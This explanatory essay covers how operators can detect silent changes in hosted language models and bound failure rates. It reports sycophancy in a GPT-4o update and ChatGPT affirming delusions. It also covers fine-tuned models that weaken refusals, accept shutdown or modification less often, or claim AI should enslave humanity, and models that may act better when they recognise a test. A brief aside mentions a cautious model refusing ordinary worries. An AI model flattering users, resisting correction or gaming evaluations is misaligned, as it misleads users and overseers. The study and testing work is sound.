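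The changes are still only suspected because no provider confirmed one. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. At least one change, at a host called Chutes, was probably superficial, since only the text of the tokens changed and the probabilities stayed the same. But the count also leaves out smaller changes. In the field test, a change counted only if S exceeded 1, meaning the probabilities of the listed tokens had moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average, and was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level for that endpoint.

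An alarm from this test doesn't identify the change or show whether it matters to tenants. Many operators can't use the test, because only 23 per cent of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned log probabilities. Providers can also restrict access later. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

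### One name, two months apart

A change in a model's probabilities may make no difference to users, or it may reverse how the model treats them. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusional and conspiratorial thinking. A second language model played a trusting user who was open to strange ideas and talked to the chatbot for 20 turns. Graders marked each reply for negative behaviours, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and positive ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

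In October 2025 they held 14 of these conversations with gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias that OpenAI points to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is using at the time. They compared the results with those from SpiralBench, an earlier project that used the same alias and the same 14 opening messages in August. The model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, but more positive than negative in October. The alias for the older GPT-4o gave roughly the same results both times, so a difference in test procedure probably doesn't explain the change.

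The size of the reversal is less certain. According to the paper, the October imbalance was as large as the August one when GPT-5 did the grading, but only about 2.6 to 1 when humans did. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, and the two human graders agreed only moderately.

This change was an improvement, and so was one in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), a study of whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things, reports that the Gemini endpoints changed twice during the research. On some extreme topics, including physical violence, the newest version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. An improvement in the model can still make an application work worse. For example, a stern prompt that a charity wrote to stop an agreeable model from encouraging its callers may make a more cautious model refuse to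 discuss ordinary worries.

Kirgis and colleagues also found large differences in the same model's behaviour between the API and the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API, and it suggested outside help about 40 times as often on the website. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller and reversed. An operator should therefore test its application by the same route its users take. Short tests can also mislead, because the two models suggested help about equally often on the website but at different times. GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation and GPT-5 mostly near the end, when a user who is getting worse needs it more.

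### What providers let outsiders check

In principle, an operator could rely on the provider's published evaluations if it knew they described the model it was using. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on 29 questions about how they disclose changes. The average was 16.4 out of 37 points, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. Eight of the nine publish release notes, but these mostly announce new models and prices. Only two flag changes that matter for safety.

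Seven providers publish numerical results from safety tests, but none lets outsiders link those results to the model it serves. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while API customers request gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI doesn't state in the report which snapshot it tested. Anthropic comes closest, because it names the fixed version it evaluated. A stronger link is feasible, since the host Replicate identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code calculated from the deployed files that changes if anyone alters them.

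One person scored all the providers. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the providers independently, so small differences between their scores mean little. The finding that no provider offers a complete link is better supported, because the researchers searched for counterexamples wherever every provider scored zero. The scorecard covers only public information, so a provider's score may not reflect how carefully it manages its updates.

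Terms of service can limit testing. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, or restrict competitive use so broadly that the restriction might cover benchmarking. A housing association that tests its own repairs assistant is not really competing with its provider, but getting permission to test in the contract would be sensible.

### An update that passed its tests

Providers test their own updates before release, but those tests can fail. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such failure, involving an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

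Before the release, the standard tests of the model's behaviour had generally looked good, and the small share of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the new version because the other results were positive.

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours. In less than a week, users of "GPT-4o" had been given the old model, the new model, the new model with an altered prompt, and the old model again.

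OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but together caused the problem. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the model. The company's A/B tests also include ratings of this kind. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well in a test of approval, so the test was weak evidence that the model was better for its users. The housing association would make the same mistake if it adjusted its prompt to raise tenants' satisfaction scores and then cited those scores as evidence that the assistant gives good advice.

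OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and announce even subtle updates. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. GPT-5's poor results in August 2025, more than three months later, suggest that the new tests didn't catch everything.

### Faults around an unchanged model

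A provider can also make answers worse without changing the model's weights. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers intermittently degraded Claude's answers. As InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains, one fault sent some requests to servers configured for a different length of input, another put stray characters into answers, and the third disrupted how the software selects the next token. At its worst, the first fault misdirected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

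One of the faults lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to Anthropic's status notes, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Anthropic announced on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes on 12 September, more than five weeks after that fault began. In an explanation quoted in a later post by Willison (2025), the company said that its evaluations had missed the degradation and that its privacy rules, which limit engineers' access to users' conversations, had slowed the investigation. Anthropic also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

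Pinning a snapshot does not protect against such faults, and a small daily test, like a small canary release, can easily miss one that affects few requests. Spreading the test's questions over the day gives the operator some chance of catching a fault that comes and goes.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported three more problems, this time in its programming assistant Claude Code and two related products. Its report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, gives the dates.

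| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium, for faster answers | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| A prompt instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April |

The API was unaffected, so a company that called the same models directly would have noticed nothing. Users of Claude Code noticed that the assistant had become forgetful and repetitive, but Anthropic's tests did not at first reproduce these problems. The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found that the instruction lowered one score by 3 per cent only after they ran a wider set of tests and removed the prompt's lines one at a time.

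### Side effects of fine-tuning

An operator that fine-tunes a model knows when it changed but may not know everything that changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Jerry Kaplan, 2026) reviews evidence that training for one purpose can alter behaviour elsewhere. Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on only harmless examples can weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code and found that it also gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity. The same code had little effect when the training examples presented it as teaching material, which suggests that the model learned from the apparent intention behind the examples as well as from their content.

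Misaligned answers can be rare. In a study of nine open models, Dickson found them in 0.68 per cent of cases after training on insecure code, compared with 0.07 per cent without it. Some models seem more resistant than others, but a model that resists one kind of bad example may be vulnerable to another.

A housing association might well train its assistant on thousands of old letters to tenants, though probably not on insecure code. Some of those letters may have blamed tenants for damp that came from a leaking roof. Kaplan tested something close to this kind of subtly bad advice.

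### Testing the test

Kaplan checked a set of questions for language models the way a laboratory checks a scale before trusting it. The laboratory confirms that the scale gives the same reading twice for the same object, tries it on known weights, and states the smallest difference it can detect. Thirty of Kaplan's questions concerned self-interest (whether the model turns down resources or access that its task doesn't need), and another 30 concerned whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each came in six wordings. Kaplan also included 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate language model labelled each reply as aligned or not, and Kaplan measured drift as the change in the percentage of aligned replies.

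The *null test* shows how much the readings vary when nothing has changed. Every model answered every question in two separate samples, so any difference between the samples was noise. Over 40 combinations of model and settings, the two self-interest samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, exactly the number that chance would lead one to expect. A team that has never run such a test can't tell whether a 3-point fall after an update means anything. (The closest earlier equivalent Kaplan found was in Chen, Zaharia and Zou's study, which reported how often the same version disagreed with itself.)

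Fine-tuning models on *known doses* of harmful data shows whether the test can detect the resulting changes. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. He compared each result with a version trained only on correct answers, rather than with the original model. This was necessary because even training on correct medical advice made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, by 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with its reasoning switched off. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons, but they agree with what Qi and colleagues found.

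*Bounds on undetected change* show how much drift a test could have missed when it finds none. The smallest drift that a test will detect 80 per cent of the time is about 2.8 times its standard error. For self-interest, this threshold was roughly 3 percentage points in Qwen with reasoning on and between 6.5 and 11 in the other cases. For harmful requests, it was 11 points or more. Halving the threshold takes four times as many questions. A better judge would have helped little, because most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers.

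These calculations are sobering for rare errors. Suppose the housing association wants to know whether an update has doubled its rate of wrong answers from 0.5 to 1 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, it would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.005² ≈ 4,700

independent answers from each version. That is more than nine months of tenants' questions. Kaplan recommends questions on which the model starts well away from the top and bottom of the scale. If the association collects difficult cases that the assistant gets right 80 per cent of the time, about 290 answers from each version will be enough to detect a fall to 70 per cent. The difficult cases won't tell the association how often tenants get wrong answers, but they can show within a day that something has changed.

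### Drift that reasoning hides

Kaplan's main finding concerns models that write out reasoning before they answer. Qwen has a mode for this, which an operator can switch off, but Llama does not. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the share of aligned answers about self-interest changed relative to the version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
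|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75 per cent harmful answers matched the comparison version to within 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights produced 30 points fewer aligned answers. On medical questions outside its training data, this version gave harmful advice 2 per cent of the time with reasoning on and 42 per cent with it off. The 3-point bound was correct with reasoning on, the only setting Kaplan had tested, but did not hold with reasoning off.

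In a separate experiment with the 75 per cent version, 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the end, hid most of the drift, reducing the measured amount from 21 points to 5. Even meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, seemed to hide some of it, although that result is less certain. The model's written reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers, so it wasn't reasoning its way to a bad conclusion and then covering it up.

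Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly true. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the developer's original safety training. Finally, reasoning moves every version towards the top of the scale, which leaves less room for differences, though this can't account for a gap of 30 points.

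Operators can often adjust how much a model reasons, trading quality against speed and cost. Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning in Claude Code in March 2026, though it did not switch reasoning off. If the association tests its fine-tuned assistant with full reasoning and later reduces the reasoning to save money, its test results may no longer apply, even though the weights are the same.

Averages can also hide drift. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, Kaplan combined seven kinds of behaviour into one score. Fully harmful training moved the combined score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score worsened by about 18 points.

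The exact figures are not a reliable guide to commercial models. Kaplan tested two small models, with 8 to 9 billion weights, and caused the drift deliberately. He tested no closed models or provider updates, and did only one training run for most doses. Readings from different servers varied by up to 3 points, about as much as the smallest drift the test could detect. Both judge models also rated the questions as very test-like, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Kaplan found no sign that this affected his results but couldn't rule it out. These limits don't apply to the method of checking a test against itself, which a team can use with any model that answers questions.

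### Checks from outside the model

The housing association can check for changes in its provider's model even though it has no access to the weights. If the API returns log probabilities, a short script can send the letter "x" every hour and alert somebody when the response changes. With or without this alarm, the association needs a regression test of perhaps 300 difficult questions, including many about gas leaks and some conversations of several turns. These should go through the same prompt, filters and retrieval as tenants' questions, but with a frozen copy of the repair handbook, so that an edit to the handbook isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

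Before relying on the regression test, the association should run it twice while nothing is changing. If the two scores differ by 3 points, a 3-point fall next month is no cause for alarm. When the provider announces a new snapshot, the association can run the old and new versions in the same week and compare them question by question. It can't run the old version after the provider withdraws it, so it should keep every answer from earlier runs.

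If a language model judges the answers, that model can change too. Constant biases in the judge do little harm in a before-and-after comparison, because they affect both sides. But if the association reaches the judge through an alias and the provider replaces the model behind it, the assistant's score may fall only because the marking has become stricter. The association can guard against this by pinning the judge's snapshot and having it mark the same 50 old answers in every run.

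If the association fine-tunes a model, it should compare three versions: the original, one trained on all the chosen letters, and one trained on the same number of letters, none of them doubtful. It should test them at every level of reasoning it might use, and report results for gas leaks, refusals and routine repairs separately. It should also have a repairs officer read some of the answers, and take the officer's concerns seriously if any seem odd, even when the scores are good. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o that didn't show up in the company's measurements.

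These checks can detect changes only in behaviour that the questions cover, and they can't prove which weights the provider is running. An organisation that needs such proof could host an open-weight model on its own machines and compare the files' hash with the one it recorded at the time of the trial. It would then have to maintain the servers itself, which includes finding faults like those Anthropic had in 2025.

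## Working out how much failure-free use is enough

To estimate how often the repairs assistant gives tenants a wrong answer, the housing association has to check its answers to ordinary questions from live use as well as to the difficult cases in its regression test. If officers read every answer for some weeks and find no mistakes, this may support the claim of at most one wrong answer in 200, depending on how many answers they read and how independent those answers are.

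### The rule of three

Let p be the assistant's true failure rate, and suppose that each of n uses succeeds or fails independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes, so we look for the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This result, known as the *rule of three*, means that after n uses without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. So 300 failure-free uses support a claim that the rate is below 1 per cent, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1 per cent. For its limit of 0.5 per cent, the association needs about 600 failure-free answers. At 6,000 questions a year, that takes about five weeks if officers check every answer,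 and two years if they check only one in twenty.

The bound means that an assistant with a failure rate above 3/n would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 3/n. Even a good assistant can fail this test. One that fails once in 1,000 answers has a fifth of the failure rate the association allows, but it has only a 55 per cent chance of getting through 600 answers without a mistake. The association can reduce this risk by planning a longer trial that tolerates a few mistakes.

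| Mistakes found | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Answers needed to support "below 0.5%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 600 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 950 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1,260 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 1,550 |

It has to choose a row before the trial starts. If it restarts the count after every mistake and waits for 600 clean answers in a row, even an assistant with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 200 will reach that run after about 3,850 questions on average, which is less than eight months of use.

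### Returning users and missing ones

The calculation assumes independent uses, but 3,000 conversations may come from only 300 people who have ten each. One tenant tends to write in the same way about the same flat, so an assistant that handles the first question well will probably handle the next. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if one person's conversations are no more alike than those of strangers, and 1 if they all turn out the same way. With m conversations per person, the effective number is approximately

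total conversations / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If ρ is 0.2, the 3,000 conversations give as much information as 3,000/2.8, or about 1,070, independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 to 0.28 per cent. Running the trial for longer with the same 300 people helps only a little, because the effective number of conversations can't exceed 300/0.2 = 1,500, however many they have. With 3,000 people having one conversation each, it would be the full 3,000. ρ can't be estimated from a record with no failures, so the operator has to take a value from similar data or assume a cautious one.

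Evidence can be correlated for other reasons too. After a burst water main, for example, forty tenants may ask the same question in one morning. Kaplan dealt with a similar problem by treating the six wordings of each test question as a single unit.

People who didn't take part in the trial are a separate problem, because no formula can supply evidence about them. Suppose the trial supports a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, but its volunteers include none of the tenants who write English as a second language. If those tenants ask 5 per cent of the questions and get wrong answers to 4 per cent of them, as in the earlier example, the overall rate is

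0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% ≈ 0.3%,

or three times what the trial suggested. More volunteers of the same kind would not have revealed this.

### Failures that nobody notices

"No failures" often means that nobody reported one. If tenants complain about only one wrong answer in ten, 3,000 answers without a complaint provide no more evidence than 300 correct answers that an officer has checked, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent. In general, if users report a share d of failures, the bound after n uses with no reported failure is 3/(n × d).

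A language model that acts as a judge can check every answer cheaply, but it makes mistakes of its own. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to allow for them. People first label a small set of answers, from which the operator estimates the judge's true positive rate (TPR, the share of wrong answers it flags) and false positive rate (FPR, the share of correct answers it flags by mistake). If the application's failure rate is exactly at the tolerated limit α, the judge should flag a share

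α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

The application passes only if the judge flags fewer answers than this, by a margin large enough to allow for chance variation in the judged answers and in the two estimated rates.

Suppose the association's judge flags 90 per cent of wrong answers and 2 per cent of correct ones. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, α′ is 2.44 per cent. A perfect assistant would still have 2 per cent of its answers flagged, so the test has to detect a difference of less than half a percentage point. If officers have labelled 1,000 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, and the judge has read 6,000 answers, the formula requires a flagged share below about 1.6 per cent, so even a perfect assistant would probably fail. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate, because 1,000 labelled answers are too few to estimate it precisely enough. The method suits looser limits better,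 and one of the paper's main illustrations uses a tolerance of 25 per cent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reduces the uncertainty by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range, but this introduces a small bias.

When failures are rare, the judge works better as a filter. It flags 120 to 150 of the 6,000 answers, and an officer reads those and discards the false alarms. If the officer finds no real mistakes, the upper bound on the mistake rate is 3/(6,000 × 0.9), or about 0.06 per cent. This assumes that the judge catches nine in ten of the mistakes the assistant makes in use, which may differ from the 50 in the labelled set.

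*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a filter of this kind in a live education product. Before calibration, its AI judges flagged 2,086 of 2,482 cases, too many for anyone to read carefully. Afterwards they flagged 72. The developers also tested the 21 judges on 570 invented examples of severe failure. The weakest judge caught only 73 per cent of its examples before calibration, and every judge caught all of its examples afterwards. But nobody had labelled the 2,482 real cases, so the drop in flags doesn't show how many real failures the judges now miss.

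The choice of judge also affects the margin of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared the usual standard errors with ones that also allow for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In tests of safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 per cent too small, so a margin of error that allowed for both would be two to three times as wide. On a safety benchmark marked by three judges, differences between the judges accounted for about 60 per cent of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5 per cent.

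Collecting more answers doesn't fix this, because the interval narrows around one judge's opinion. In a simulation based on pairs of chatbot answers, Messing found that nominal 95 per cent intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the whole panel's average verdict only 78 per cent of the time once the sample reached 2,000 pairs. Repeating the test with the same judge, as in Kaplan's null test, doesn't reveal the problem either. On the safety benchmark, using three judges with three prompts would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost, and many further repetitions would add little.

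### A new version every two weeks

Suppose an application handles 100 conversations a day and its operator releases a new version every 14 days, so each version handles 1,400 conversations. If all of them succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,400, or about 0.2 per cent, and no version's own record can support a much lower bound. If users return as often as in the earlier example, the 1,400 conversations count as only 500 independent ones, and the bound rises to 0.6 per cent.

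The timing makes this worse, because the version reaches the full 1,400 uses only on the day the operator replaces it. Until then, people are relying on less evidence, and after a week the bound is still above 0.4 per cent.

The association's assistant gets about 115 questions a week. If every weekly correction to the repair handbook counted as a new version, no version would get enough use to show a failure rate below 2.6 per cent, so none could meet the limit of 0.5 per cent. An application that had 100 conversations a day and kept one version for a year would get 36,500 uses and a bound below 0.01 per cent. An operator who wants a tight limit can therefore release less often, find more users, or show that evidence from earlier versions still applies.

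### What operation alone can prove

Long before language models, engineers had shown how little a clean record proves about very rare failures. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a figure often quoted for airliners. They supposed that an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t is

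t₀ / (t₀ + t).

An application that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of running another 9,000. To have an even chance of running a billion more hours, it would first have to run a billion hours without failure, which is about 114,000 years.

Finding and repairing faults brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. In test data from a military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the average time between failures grew by a factor of 3.7 while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which could make the program worse by any amount.

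Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to prove such extreme reliability. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not let designers assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add other protection. The association should treat gas leaks the same way. If 60 messages a year mention gas, a full year without a mistake can only put the upper bound on the failure rate at 5 per cent. Officers could test the assistant on 3,000 invented messages, but the result would apply only to leaks that tenants describe in the ways the officers imagined. The coded rule about the emergency number protects tenants better than either record.

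Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. Human driving in the United States resulted in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

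That is the most favourable case. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, investigators would need to see (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. That would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. The association would need 96 wrong answers for an equally precise estimate. At a rate of one in 200, that would take 19,200 questions, or more than three years of use.

On a mailing list, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars driving for an hour on 250 days a year could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock had asked what a company could show before anyone allowed that many of its cars onto the roads. He agreed that they were normally wrong to assume that the car and its conditions don't change. But he thought the calculation was useful because it shows how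 little anyone can prove from a driving record, even in the best case.

Self-driving companies have since gathered much more evidence. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Its figures imply three such crashes when about 50 would be expected from human drivers, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The evidence for a single city can be much weaker. In Atlanta, Waymo had no such crashes in 5.4 million miles, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.2. A driver with the average human crash rate would have about a 30 per cent chance of having none over that distance (e⁻¹·² ≈ 0.30).

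Outcomes that happen more often can be tested with fewer miles. Waymo had driven enough in Atlanta to show significantly fewer crashes with injuries and fewer in which an airbag opened. The earlier *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* examined only the kinds of crash that could be tested statistically with 56.7 million miles. These crashes are a proxy for deaths, though a much closer one than a benchmark score is for a tenant's safety. Waymo also changed its software while it accumulated the miles, so the record covers a series of versions.

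A new release needs approval before it has a record of its own. To make this decision, companies use a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, supported by several kinds of evidence. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out Waymo's approval guidelines. Waymo (2025) describes twelve criteria, which cover stated requirements, performance in the places where the cars will operate, known risks and the monitoring that should catch new ones. The company doesn't think any single measure is enough to justify approval.

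Regulators have taken a similar approach. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have audited safety management, show that their test environments are credible, and keep monitoring cars on the road. The cars must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website about vehicle regulation, the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with a pass mark. This answers Kalra and Paddock by adding other evidence to the miles driven, but it leaves more to the judgement of the people who assess the safety case.

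### Credit for an earlier version's record

IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles, cover control systems whose failure could hurt people. Both let a manufacturer argue that a component is "proven in use" and so use its field record in place of some of the evidence about its development. Broadly, the component must be identical or nearly identical to the one with that record, the new conditions of use must match the old ones, and the manufacturer must have had a dependable way to learn of failures.

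A pinned model snapshot with an unchanged prompt could meet these conditions if it moved to a district with similar tenants and repairs. An application that reaches its model through an alias may not meet the first condition. If a component has changed slightly, somebody has to judge how similar it is to the old version. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that no convincing measure of similarity existed for software, and asked whether an automatic landing system should count as similar to a system for flying the whole aircraft.

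A developer's past success with updates is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each update has the same unknown chance of being harmless, and we start with no opinion about that chance. After n harmless updates in a row, the probability that the next will be harmless is (n + 1)/(n + 2), according to a formula that Littlewood and Strigini apply to software methods. After ten harmless updates, there is still a one in twelve chance that the eleventh does harm. Even this estimate assumes that the eleventh is the same kind of change as the first ten.

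The upper bound on the failure rate can depend heavily on how much use of earlier versions is counted. An application with a new version every two weeks and 1,400 uses of each has 36,400 uses in a year. If none of the 26 versions changed the failure rate, a year without failures supports a bound of 0.008 per cent. If only the latest version's use counts, its record supports a bound of only 0.2 per cent.

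Bayesian methods offer a way to work between these extremes. They start with a probability for each possibility, based on other evidence, and revise it as results come in. Suppose earlier versions failed once in 2,000 uses. After testing an update, the team is 90 per cent sure that this rate still holds, but sees a 10 per cent chance that the rate has risen to once in 500. The probability of 1,400 clean uses is 0.9995¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50 in the first case and 0.998¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.06 in the second. After a clean two weeks, the probability of the worse rate is

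(0.10 × 0.06) / (0.10 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 1.3%.

If the team had initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, the same clean record would have left an 11 per cent chance of the worse rate. Strigini makes the same point about cars, where the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence even with methods that allow for a change in the vehicle. A team that expects its update to be harmless therefore has to justify that expectation with evidence such as regression tests.

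Teams may also be too optimistic about their own work. Conservative Bayesian methods guard against this by considering many possible starting beliefs and reporting the least favourable result. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive such worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure, assuming that failures are independent and have a constant probability. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) covers tests whose results may depend on one another, which is a closer match for an application with returning users. With either method, the assessor still has to judge whether an update resembles the version before it.

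### Succeeding on average and succeeding every time

A low average failure rate may not be enough if people need the same task to work every time. This matters most for *agents*, applications in which a model carries out a task in several steps, such as finding a tenant's record, choosing a contractor and booking a visit. If an agent succeeds in 90 per cent of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent.

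Runs of the same task are seldom independent. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and never at the tenth also averages 90 per cent, yet it completes eight runs in a row on 90 per cent of its tasks. As *ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes, raising the single-run rate to a power is correct only under independence. An agent that averages 90 per cent can complete anywhere between 43 and 90 per cent of its tasks eight times running, and only repeated runs can establish the actual share.

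Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. The last column of the table is the single-run rate cubed, which would equal the three-run rate if all tasks were equally hard and runs were independent.

| Model | Success in a single run | Success in three runs out of three | Single-run rate cubed |
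|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

All three models were far more consistent than the simple calculation predicts, because their failures were concentrated in particular tasks. But they were less consistent than their averages suggest. In ten runs, a GPT-5 agent completed about 78 per cent of tasks at least once but only 36 per cent every time. Trying again would therefore help with about two tasks in five. The agent failed roughly another one in five on all ten runs.

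Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words made two smaller models more consistent but a third less so. Clearer instructions helped more. Spelling out what counted as success raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three attempts from 45 to 58 per cent. Cosmetic changes to the computer's screen lowered Claude's share from 61 to 56 per cent. An operator could cause a similar drop by redesigning a form without changing what it does.

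*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each five times on every task. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but the study's overall measure of reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on more open-ended research. Most models coped well with simulated faults in their tools, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. The study used only two benchmarks and one agent setup for each, so other setups might do better.

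Newer models can be very consistent on one kind of decision and unreliable on another. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of a set of analytical tasks that required them to decide whether to go ahead, divert or stop. When the right decision was to stop, GPT-6 Astra got each task either right in all three attempts or wrong in all three. But 11 of the 13 agents got no task right in all three attempts when the right decision was to divert, and the best agent did so on only 11 per cent of those tasks.

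Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before they move an agent from a pilot to production, with stricter levels where no person reviews its actions. The housing association could run each of the 300 difficult questions in its regression test eight times and count how many the assistant gets right every time, sometimes or never. The resulting 2,400 answers would measure consistency well but would cover only 300 questions.

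## Deciding which updates keep the status and which restart the evidence

The evidence for a stable label comes from particular versions of an application, and few versions last long. An editor at the housing association may want the prompt to mention condensation, or the provider may announce that it is retiring the model snapshot. For each change, the association has to decide whether its old evidence still counts, whether a few tests can renew it, or whether the assistant goes back to experimental status.

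### Re-approving every change, or trusting every change

The strictest policy treats every changed version as a new application. American device regulation started close to this position. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, expects it to stay largely the same, and generally requires another submission for later changes. The consultancy Innolitics found that the median AI device cleared in 2025 waited 142 days, long enough for an application updated every two weeks to go through ten versions.

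A strict policy delays repairs as well as experiments, so people keep using a version with a known fault while the fix waits for approval. Refusing all changes doesn't preserve performance either. The hospital systems Kopanitsa followed lost calibration even though nobody changed them.

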